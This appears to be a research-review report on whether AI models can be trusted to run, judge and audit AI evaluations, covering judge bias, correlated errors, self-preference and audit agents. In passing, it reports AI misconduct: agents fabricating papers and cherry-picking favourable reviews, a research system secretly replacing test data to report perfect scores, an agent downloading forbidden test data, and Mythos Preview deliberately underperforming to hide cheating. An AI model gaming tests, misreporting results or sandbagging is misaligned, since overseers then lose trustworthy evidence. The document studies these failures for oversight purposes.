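- The researchers specifically told the main agent to check its sub-agents' work.
- The agents had to produce a paper, but they could write one about a negative result. InnovationEval compared agents by the size of their improvement, and SciIntegrity-Bench's prompt forbade them to report failure.
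- A separate model repeatedly reviewed the finished draft and never recommended acceptance, so an unsupported positive claim was unlikely to get through easily.

Nobody varied these features one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative finding when the researchers repeated the second project with different software, so the behaviour was not unique to Opus 4.8.

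The agents still drew conclusions that were too broad, but now from negative results. In the project on tabular data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The reviewing model had raised almost the same objection. The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of running the stronger experiments they needed.

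There were also signs that the agents used evidence selectively. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought its results came from choices the agent made after seeing the data. Both agents' final reports to the researchers highlighted a favourable verdict from the most lenient of several AI reviewing tools, although the other reviews were much more negative. Some collaborators thought the early retreat to a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but Kirgis and colleagues defined reward hacking more narrowly, to cover only papers that win a high score with an attractive but unsupported result.

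Two projects can show that agents sometimes drop a marketable claim without a person telling them to, but two are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if half of all such papers contained cherry-picked results, two chosen at random would both be free of them a quarter of the time.

### Company reports have similar problems

People who write evaluation reports also conclude from limited tests that a model lacks a capability. In 2025, critics examined reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that their models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, and found that the results mostly did not support those conclusions.

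OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that the model was just below its threshold for high risk, but didn't explain how it reached that judgement or what result would have changed it.

In other cases, the test may have underestimated the model. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it allowed several attempts. Meta's model scored 5% on one set of cybersecurity tests, and other researchers later raised this to 100% with a better setup. A low score shows that a model failed under particular conditions, so to conclude that it lacks the ability, evaluators also need evidence that a better setup would not have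 helped.

The critics chose some of their examples because the problems were visible, so we can't use them to estimate a human error rate to compare with the models'. Human performance also depends on who is writing. The experts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, who wrote for other doctors, kept close to the original findings. The researchers expect more exaggeration from press offices and marketing departments, which have stronger reasons to promote a result. A company reporting on its own model has similar reasons.

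## Would another model reach the same interpretation, and does it matter whose model it is?

Another model, or the same model on a second attempt, often draws a different conclusion from the same results, even when both analyses are defensible. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter most when a developer uses one version of its model to evaluate the next.

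### Choices that can change a finding

An analyst has to choose the judge, the rubric, the unit the judge labels (a message or a whole run, for example), the runs to leave out and the statistical test. Each choice usually has several reasonable options.

Suppose evaluators want to know whether agent B gives up more often than agent A. Each agent makes 100 attempts, but 10 of A's and 20 of B's hit the token limit before they finish. The evaluators could count those runs, because the agent had a chance to give up in them, or leave them out, because nobody knows how they would have ended. They also have two judges to choose from. These invented results show what could happen:

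| Judge | Runs counted | A gives up | B gives up | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 33 of 100 (33%) | 0.04 |
| X | Finished only | 18 of 90 (20%) | 23 of 80 (29%) | 0.18 |
| Y | All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.43 |
| Y | Finished only | 23 of 90 (26%) | 19 of 80 (24%) | 0.79 |

The difference is statistically significant only with judge X and all the runs. With judge Y and only the finished runs, B gives up slightly less often than A. The significant result also depends on the test, since a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of 0.04 and Fisher's exact test, also common, gives about 0.055. If the evaluators also had two reasonable rubrics and two units of analysis to choose from, they could produce 32 different reports and would publish only one of them.

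### One judge, five readings

In October 2026, Pilditch and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs published a case study showing how such choices affect a real analysis. They used their tool, Transect, on the long run described earlier, in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, produced 580 outputs and launched 79 sub-agents.

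The researchers defined ten research activities, such as hypothesising, debugging and writing up, plus an "other" category. A judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, read each of the main agent's outputs with up to three outputs on either side and labelled it with one principal activity. The judge labelled every output five times, and the researchers used the most common label in their analysis.

All five labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%). The judge was least stable on "reflecting" and "evidence interpretation", which are easy to confuse. But the researchers had no human labels, so they could not tell how many of the 474 were right.

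The judge labelled only two outputs "hypothesising", compared with 56 "reflecting" and 27 "evidence interpretation", and it labelled none "analysis design". Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have done little hypothesising, or that the judge may have missed it because each output could have only one label and hypothesising may have been secondary or spread across several outputs.

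Some details support the second explanation. Both outputs labelled "hypothesising" were plans to derive theoretical results for a detector the agent had already proposed, so the idea for the detector must have come up somewhere else. The labels also covered only the main agent's outputs, while sub-agents did most of the work. But under a separate set of labels specific to this project, only about 22,000 of 14.5 million tokens counted as thinking of solutions. That points towards the first explanation, although the same judge produced those labels too.

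Even correct labels would not show why the agent did so little hypothesising. It might be biased towards routine work, or its scaffold might support scientific work poorly. The researchers suggest changing the setup, for example by requiring the agent to compare several ideas before it starts writing, and checking whether the pattern changes. Before that, an evaluator could let the judge assign several labels to each output and have experts label a sample. Transect can also run a panel of different judges, or test whether renaming the categories changes the labels, but the expert labels would still be needed.

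### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Several research groups have given the same data to many AI analysts to see how far their conclusions differ. The human baseline for agreement is low. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 29 human teams analysed the same football data to find out whether referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

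Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a US stock fund and asked six questions about how the market had changed, including whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both answers are correct, because the fund's price rose and fewer shares changed hands for more money. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between agents. An evaluator who asks whether a new agent "does more work" could get a similar split between models that count tokens and models that count completed steps.

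Different models also preferred different measures. To assess market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted shares to measure volume, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who used only OpenAI's models would have seen almost unanimous agreement that volume fell, and could easily have taken it for a robust finding.

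The two developers' models did agree when the question left little room for interpretation. Both sets of agents found a typical fall of 6.2% a year in the gap between buying and selling prices.

Agents that see each other's work can also agree because they copy it. In Gao and Xiao's study, written reviews from other agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% within some families of measures, but much of that drop came from copying. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's output files. Evaluators who want a second opinion should therefore keep the second model from seeing the first one's answer.

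Bertran and colleagues had AI agents built on four language models run 4,946 analyses across three datasets. One dataset came from an AI evaluation, a trial by the research organisation METR of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to complete coding tasks. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate, but the agents chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to use. The prompts ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it.

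The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed between those extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, with the largest gap in the METR trial. A model auditor rejected a third of all runs for problems such as invented results. Excluding those runs reduced the effect of the prompts but did not remove it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

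Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that telling agents to hold a belief could be enough to change their conclusions. They gave agents opposing views on a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration views tended to report that immigration increased support, and those with anti-immigration views that it reduced support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

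The agents still reached opposing conclusions when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real link, though the gap was smaller. At least some of the gap must therefore have come from the agents' choices. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. The results moved apart as the agents decided what to try next, and further apart when the agents picked a final analysis. This may be why Miao and colleagues, whose agents had to search through many analyses, found a larger effect of belief than Bertran and colleagues did. The studies also used different data and wording, so this explanation is only a guess.

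These choices are hard to spot in a finished report. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. An evaluator who asks a model to "explain why our new agent is better" may get a competent analysis whose conclusion would have been different with another prompt. The report should therefore include the prompt along with the code.

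One solution is to run all the defensible analyses and report the range. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the choices in a published study and another reject the invalid options before anyone saw a result. They then ran combinations of the remaining options. They did this for ten management papers, at a median cost of $56 each. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. These percentages depend on which options the agents thought of, so they can't be read as the probability that the conclusion is true. In the trading experiment, for example, no Claude agent used a method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, although the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it.

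### Average quality and the spread around it

Some of the variation between analyses comes from plain mistakes. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) entered ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in a statistics competition that human experts had taken part in ten years earlier. Each entry was a script that estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. The organisers knew the true effects, and the entrants wrote their scripts without seeing the data.

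The researchers asked the model for 20 separate scripts using the same prompt:

| Result | Scripts |
| --- | --- |
| About as accurate as a mid-ranking human entry | 8 |
| Ran, but less accurate | 4 |
| Ran, with extreme errors | 5 |
| Did not run | 3 |

None of the scripts matched the best human entries. For the five with extreme errors, the typical error (a root mean square) ranged from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. These scripts contained subtle conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly. The worst one looked well calibrated by one measure, because its 95% intervals were on average 75 billion standard deviations wide and so contained the true effect close to 95% of the time.

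Someone who asked the model for one script would have had a 40% chance of getting respectable expert work and a 25% chance of getting an extreme error. The average quality of the model's analyses doesn't show that risk.

Codex 5.2 is no longer a current model, and an agent that could test its script on trial data would probably notice an error of 219 billion standard deviations, though it might miss an error of three. The human entrants were also statisticians who had chosen to compete, and were probably better at analysis than the typical person who analyses an evaluation. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that six models' analyses varied even between runs with identical settings. It recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

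### A consistent judge can still be wrong

Repeated runs expose random mistakes, but not mistakes that a judge makes every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements, most of which involved choosing the better of two responses. They showed the judges the same pairs in both orders, so a judge without position bias should favour each position equally often.

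Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it favoured one position over the other by roughly 69% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a split of about 62% to 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no position bias, so an evaluator can avoid the problem by testing judges for it. A judge's ranking on one benchmark was a poor guide to its ranking on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a test of matching human preferences and 20th on a test of recognising correct answers.

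Norman and colleagues also warn that the raw percentage of agreement with people makes judges look too good, because some of it would happen by chance. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

On the preference test, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement cannot explain most of that difference. If the three possible labels (A wins, B wins or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the low kappa probably reflects mainly how the judges handle ties. The researchers also used a single prompt template and switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, which may have made some judges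 look worse than they are in practice.

A judge can also be stable because it fails to notice changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, altered texts in small ways and measured how seven judges responded. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style, but only 0.319 for responding to changes in what they were supposed to judge. They usually noticed when a claim became broader, but mostly missed it when a claim became more certain. Such a judge might notice a change from "Python bugs" to "software bugs" in a report, but miss a change from "may plan better" to "plans better".

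Sometimes the judge measures something other than what the study intended. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a multi-agent study that was supposed to count false claims. Its judge instead flagged any statement that was incompatible with the truth, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake appeared to have made the false claim itself. Switching models would not have fixed this, since three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the same way. The error biased the study's comparison instead of just adding noise, because these reports were more common under some of the conditions being compared. Reading a few of the flagged statements could have revealed the problem.

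### How much a second model's agreement is worth

If two judges make independent errors, their agreement is strong evidence. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is correct. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are right about 70% of the time and both are wrong about 10% of the time, so when they agree, they are right only 87% of the time.

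That correlation comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine judges from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

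**effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2**

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them.

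How unusual this is depends on what we compare it with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if they are otherwise unconnected. Kohli allowed for difficulty by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, the questions that people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models. Kohli also deliberately included many questions that divided people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

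The choice of baseline is even more important for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each pair of models had errors that correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation arises because events are unpredictable. Two forecasters who both give something a 60% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens, even if they reasoned well and independently.

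*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly avoids this problem by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. According to Kohli, the figure was 60% on some benchmarks. It would be 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question.

A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier model. The judges may have shared training, or they may all have read the rubric too literally. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, which would make all the judges look wrong in the same places. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model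 judges agreed closely with one another, but their shared scoring pattern differed from the human scores.

The figure of 2.2 votes may not apply to agent transcripts, since none of these experiments involved them. Still, the experiments suggest that evaluators should not treat three agreeing judges as three separate confirmations.

Disagreement between judges is often more useful than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two judges disagree, at least one is wrong. In one case, a second judge passed twice as many AI-written papers for integrity as the first had. This showed that the pass rate depended on the judge, but it didn't show which judge to believe.

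### Models that evaluate their own family

A judge might also favour its own developer's models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its report on the model's abilities and safety), Anthropic says it often uses Claude to review transcripts and describes a test for this bias. Claude models scored the safety of an agent's behaviour on a ten-point scale. The prompt named either Claude or another company's model as the source of the transcript.

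Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was below 0.1 and not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured them more clearly, especially when the prompt included a reminder that it was Claude, and Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably biased in three of the four versions of the test.

A bias of 0.2 points would rarely change a verdict unless the score was close to a cut-off. But the test changed only the stated author. All the transcripts came from a weaker model, which Anthropic chose so that the judges would not be grading their own work, so the test can't show whether a judge favours a style it recognises without a label. It also can't detect whether a judge that favours no model would overlook a harmful action because its training, like the agent's, led it to treat that action as normal.

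The analyses by Bertran and colleagues show how hard favouritism is to identify in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models. That could be favouritism, or Sonnet 4.5 could have done better work. Under the prompt that most strongly encouraged a search for support, it rejected 48% of its own runs and only 32% of Haiku 4.5's, so it was not always lenient with itself. People would have to check a sample of each model's runs to find out which explanation is right.

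The Mythos Preview card also gives an example in which a model's flags would have been misleading without human review. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for signs of deliberate underperformance in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher reviewed the 20 cases that scored above a low threshold and judged that only one showed possible underperformance. In that case, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers but submitted a less accurate result so that its cheating would look less suspicious. Several of the other cases were refusals or attempts to avoid cheating, and in one, Sonnet 4.6 misjudged a long transcript because it had seen only part of it.

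Developers also use models to work on the evaluation software. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The essay objects that Anthropic then largely dismissed the risk because it had found no evidence of danger. If Anthropic used the same infrastructure to look for that evidence, finding none can't fully answer the concern.

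Even if it isn't cheating, a model that misunderstands a task could repair the grader to match that misunderstanding and later pass the test because its answers contain the same mistake. Evaluators can check for this by having a person review the code changes and by grading saved answers with both the old and new versions of the grader.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the same card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained more broadly that most of it was "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators with real authority.

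The same issue arose in May 2026, when Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to help evaluate its successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts and scored how well the new model followed the company's constitution, and a variant of Opus 4.7 helped run the automated audits. Anthropic (2026) concluded in the system card that catastrophic risks from deploying Opus 4.8 remained low. The two models come from the same family and probably share much of their training, so a good score from Opus 4.7 may partly reflect shared assumptions.

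Anthropic acknowledged that the constitution scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but was reassured by a self-preference test, which can't detect errors the models share. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4.8, which provides some independent evidence, though on fewer scenarios. The conclusion about risk may still be right, but agreement among models from the same family supports it less than one might assume from the number of automated checks.

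For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade responses to 250 prompts that Claude had already graded for even-handedness. The two graders differed most on responses from Meta's Llama 4. When people looked into the discrepancies, they found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. The models disagreed because they counted different things as even-handed, which people could not have learned from the scores alone.

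## What do reviewers catch, and does a second model help them?

Human reviewers miss many errors in finished reports, and some errors can't be detected from the report alone. Auditors detect far more errors when they can search the code and transcripts, and a model can help by doing the searching. But in a small experiment, reviewers with this help found only about a tenth of the errors that researchers had inserted. A model can also make human review worse, because people who see its answer first tend to agree with it.

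### Errors on the page

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes that human readers had missed in 2,500 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning venues between 2018 and 2025. They counted only objective mistakes, such as a wrong calculation, an invalid proof or a number that contradicts a table. GPT-5 listed possible mistakes in each paper, then rechecked the list in a separate step and removed apparent false alarms.

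This checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper. Most were minor, but about 27% of the papers had a flagged mistake that was potentially substantive, meaning it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million. In another, an invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

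The researchers examined 316 of the flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Many of the false alarms came from software that had garbled a formula while converting the paper to text. To estimate recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because the researchers measured precision only on papers with at least one substantive flag, and inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

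Most of these papers were probably written by people, so people publish many errors too. But the figure is not a human baseline for the misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, because the checker read only the finished paper. It could detect that two numbers disagreed, but not that a number came from the wrong run.

Models catch much less when they write an ordinary review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference submissions and had two models review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the submission. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results gave 2.25.

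When asked for a normal review, the models found 12.1% of the errors, compared with 22.2% when also told to check numbers against tables and descriptions against figures. Under the normal prompt, one model caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. Neither model caught any errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

The models' overall scores also barely distinguished rejected papers from accepted ones. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Working from the text alone, both models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores and lowered the share of errors the models found. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

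Alharbi tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which are well behind the best models of 2026, so a current model would probably find more errors. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did much better, but it used a stronger model, a prompt devoted to finding mistakes and a different set of errors. Of these three differences, only the prompt's effect is clear, because Alharbi changed the prompt while keeping the models and errors the same. Neither study had people search for the same inserted errors, so neither shows whether models or human reviewers find more of them.

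Even when a model notices a problem, its verdict may not change. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents fabricated entire papers and model reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave a score high enough for acceptance. The judge of the food-ordering agent likewise noted faults that never led it to fail a conversation.

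Human reviewers have their own reasons to stop checking. Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of peer review in which superficial reading saves a reviewer more time as submissions multiply. Once most reviewers read superficially, authors gain more from papers that merely look sound, which adds to the workload and makes careful checking even less attractive. A reward large enough to keep careful review common may be too small to restore it once it is rare. The researchers chose the numbers for illustration, so the model describes a possible mechanism rather than a forecast. The mechanism could also apply to evaluation teams, which have far more output than they can read.

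### What the report leaves out

Some flaws can't be seen in the finished report because the evidence for them is in the code and logs. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) looked for such flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The systems had to learn hidden rules for sorting sequences of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it in training.

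Researchers normally hold back the test data until the end, because choosing a method by its test score produces the same false gains as reporting the best of several noisy runs. Both systems used test scores to choose which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues showed this by giving each system five candidate experiments, then reversing the test scores so that the candidate with the weakest training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Readers can't detect this kind of selection from a paper that presents only the chosen experiment.

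The systems also changed the data, sometimes without disclosing it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) reported in an earlier version of the study that they had deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest score could not go much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In runs like these, it had often replaced the test with a smaller or synthetic dataset.

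The auditor in this study was another language model. It received rules for spotting one kind of flaw and had to decide whether a project contained it. Half of the projects did, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript (F1 score 0.42) and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code (F1 score 0.81).

The earlier version of the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor and had lower overall accuracy, but it gives separate results for four kinds of flaw:

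| Flaw | Origin of the flawed cases | Accuracy, manuscript only | Accuracy with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | Natural | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | Natural | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Misusing metrics | Inserted | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Training on test data | Inserted | 45.5% | 80.0% |

Access to the records improved accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for the inserted flaws, but only 16 for the natural ones. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers inserted the flaws. To create cases of training on test data, they altered the code and logs of existing projects. If they didn't also change the manuscript, it contained no sign of the flaw. The gain on natural flaws is therefore better evidence of how much the records help, and it is still substantial.

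The auditor also made many mistakes with full access. The 2026 scores imply that it caught roughly 79% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about 16% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one project in ten had a particular flaw, nearly two-thirds of the auditor's flags would be false. The test also specified which flaw to look for, while a reviewer of a real report usually doesn't know that in advance.

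Luo and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so the 53.7% does not measure how well people review. But a person who had only the manuscript would lack the same evidence.

### An audit agent with organised records

A model can do much better when it has a list of claims to check and well-organised records to check them against. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every request to one of its agents. Each checkpoint contains the agents' conversations, the results and the current draft, and the system keeps every version of the code. A separate model, the audit agent, can search these records but can't change them.

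To test the audit agent, the researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on a project that classified variable stars. They had a Claude model alter 25 of the claims, each in one of eight ways. These included changing a result or a sample size, exaggerating an effect, misdescribing the method, removing a limitation and adding a validation step that had never happened. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of claims.

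The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5%. An auditor that missed one altered claim and wrongly flagged one sound claim in each set of 50 would score 96%.

Without the records, the same auditor scored only 26.8%, which means it missed more than two-thirds of the altered claims. Flagging every claim would have scored 67%.

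The organisation of the records also mattered. The researchers ran the same test on two other systems, and the auditor did worse on both even with full records. One alteration raised a coverage figure in a report from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file that contained the true figure. Another alteration removed a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three audits missed this, because the evidence was spread over several experiments. Queen and colleagues had other models rate the difficulty of the alterations, and differences in difficulty did not explain DiscoveryAgent's advantage.

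A claim can match the records and still be wrong, for example if an agent used the wrong data and described it faithfully. Audits found some naturally occurring mistakes of this kind. An audit agent discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data during a protein project, against its instructions. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the later work. Another audit showed that the system had sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, a mistake that takes some knowledge of biology to recognize and that undermined its conclusion in that round.

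A second model can also catch errors during the work, as the supervising agent did when its sub-agents invented or misrepresented results. The word-matching checker can catch some errors in numbers without a language model.

### Eight reviewers and 36 errors

Queen and colleagues then tested whether the audit agent helps people. They had a model write a paper about an early stage of the protein project, and asked language models to propose errors that would misrepresent the code or logs. From the 75 proposals, they removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could realistically find in the time available, then inserted the remaining 36 into the paper.

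Eight participants each had up to an hour to review the paper. Four of them, chosen at random, had only the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 | |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 | 1.6 |
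| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) | 9 |
| Different inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 | 14 |

The paper gives two figures for the audit agent's advantage, both based on the numbers in the table. Reviewers with the agent found, on average, 14 times as many inserted errors as those without it, and the share of their reported problems that matched an inserted error was nine times as high. The second figure is smaller because they also reported more problems.

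Both ratios depend on a single match in the group without the agent. If those four reviewers had found two errors in total, the ratios would have been about 7 and 4.5. The groups are also so small that an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.03 even if every reviewer with the agent had found more errors than every reviewer without it. The agent probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

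The experiment doesn't show how much the model and the extra records each helped, because one group had both and the other had neither. A reviewer with an ordinary coding agent and the same code might have done nearly as well, or the checkpoints might have been essential.

It's also unclear how many of the other reported problems were real. A model matched the reports to the list of inserted errors, and its answers were almost identical over five runs. But a reported problem that wasn't on the list could still be a real flaw in the AI-written paper, so the 20 unmatched reports from the group without the agent and the 19 from the group with it may not all be false alarms. In the abstract, "valid errors" refers only to the inserted errors.

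For anyone who relies on human review, the most important result is how few of the 36 errors reviewers found. The average reviewer found 3.50 with the audit agent, which is less than 10%, and less than 1% without it.

This result doesn't contradict the audit agent's score of 96.5%, because the tasks were very different. The agent had to give a verdict on each claim in a list of 50. The reviewers had a whole paper, an hour, and no list, so they had to decide what to ask about. The researchers had also removed the easiest errors. An evaluator could make the human task more like the automated one by having a model list every claim in a report and compare each with the records, then giving a person the mismatches and the relevant passages.

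A person is still useful at that point. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then withdrew the objection because the two numbers measured different things. A reviewer who had copied the agent's findings would have reported a mistake that didn't exist.

### When the model answers first

People don't always challenge a model in this way. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, by accepting its wrong answers or overlooking problems it did not flag.

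In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (ACL 2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how a model's suggestions affect human labels. In a preregistered experiment, 410 people chose which themes applied to quotes from community conversations, producing more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

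The suggestions did not save time. In the main dataset, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They also adopted many of the suggested labels, which significantly changed how often each theme appeared. When Schroeder and colleagues used these assisted labels as the answer key, the same models scored significantly higher.

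Inattention doesn't seem to explain this. Annotators failed 11.6% of the questions that tested basic understanding, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Annotators also rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the screen identified them as AI suggestions.

The themes were subjective, and annotators often disagreed even without help, so some of the changes may have been improvements, for example if a suggestion reminded someone of a theme they had missed. The experiment can't separate these from cases where people gave up a better answer of their own. Either way, the assisted labels were not an independent test of the model.

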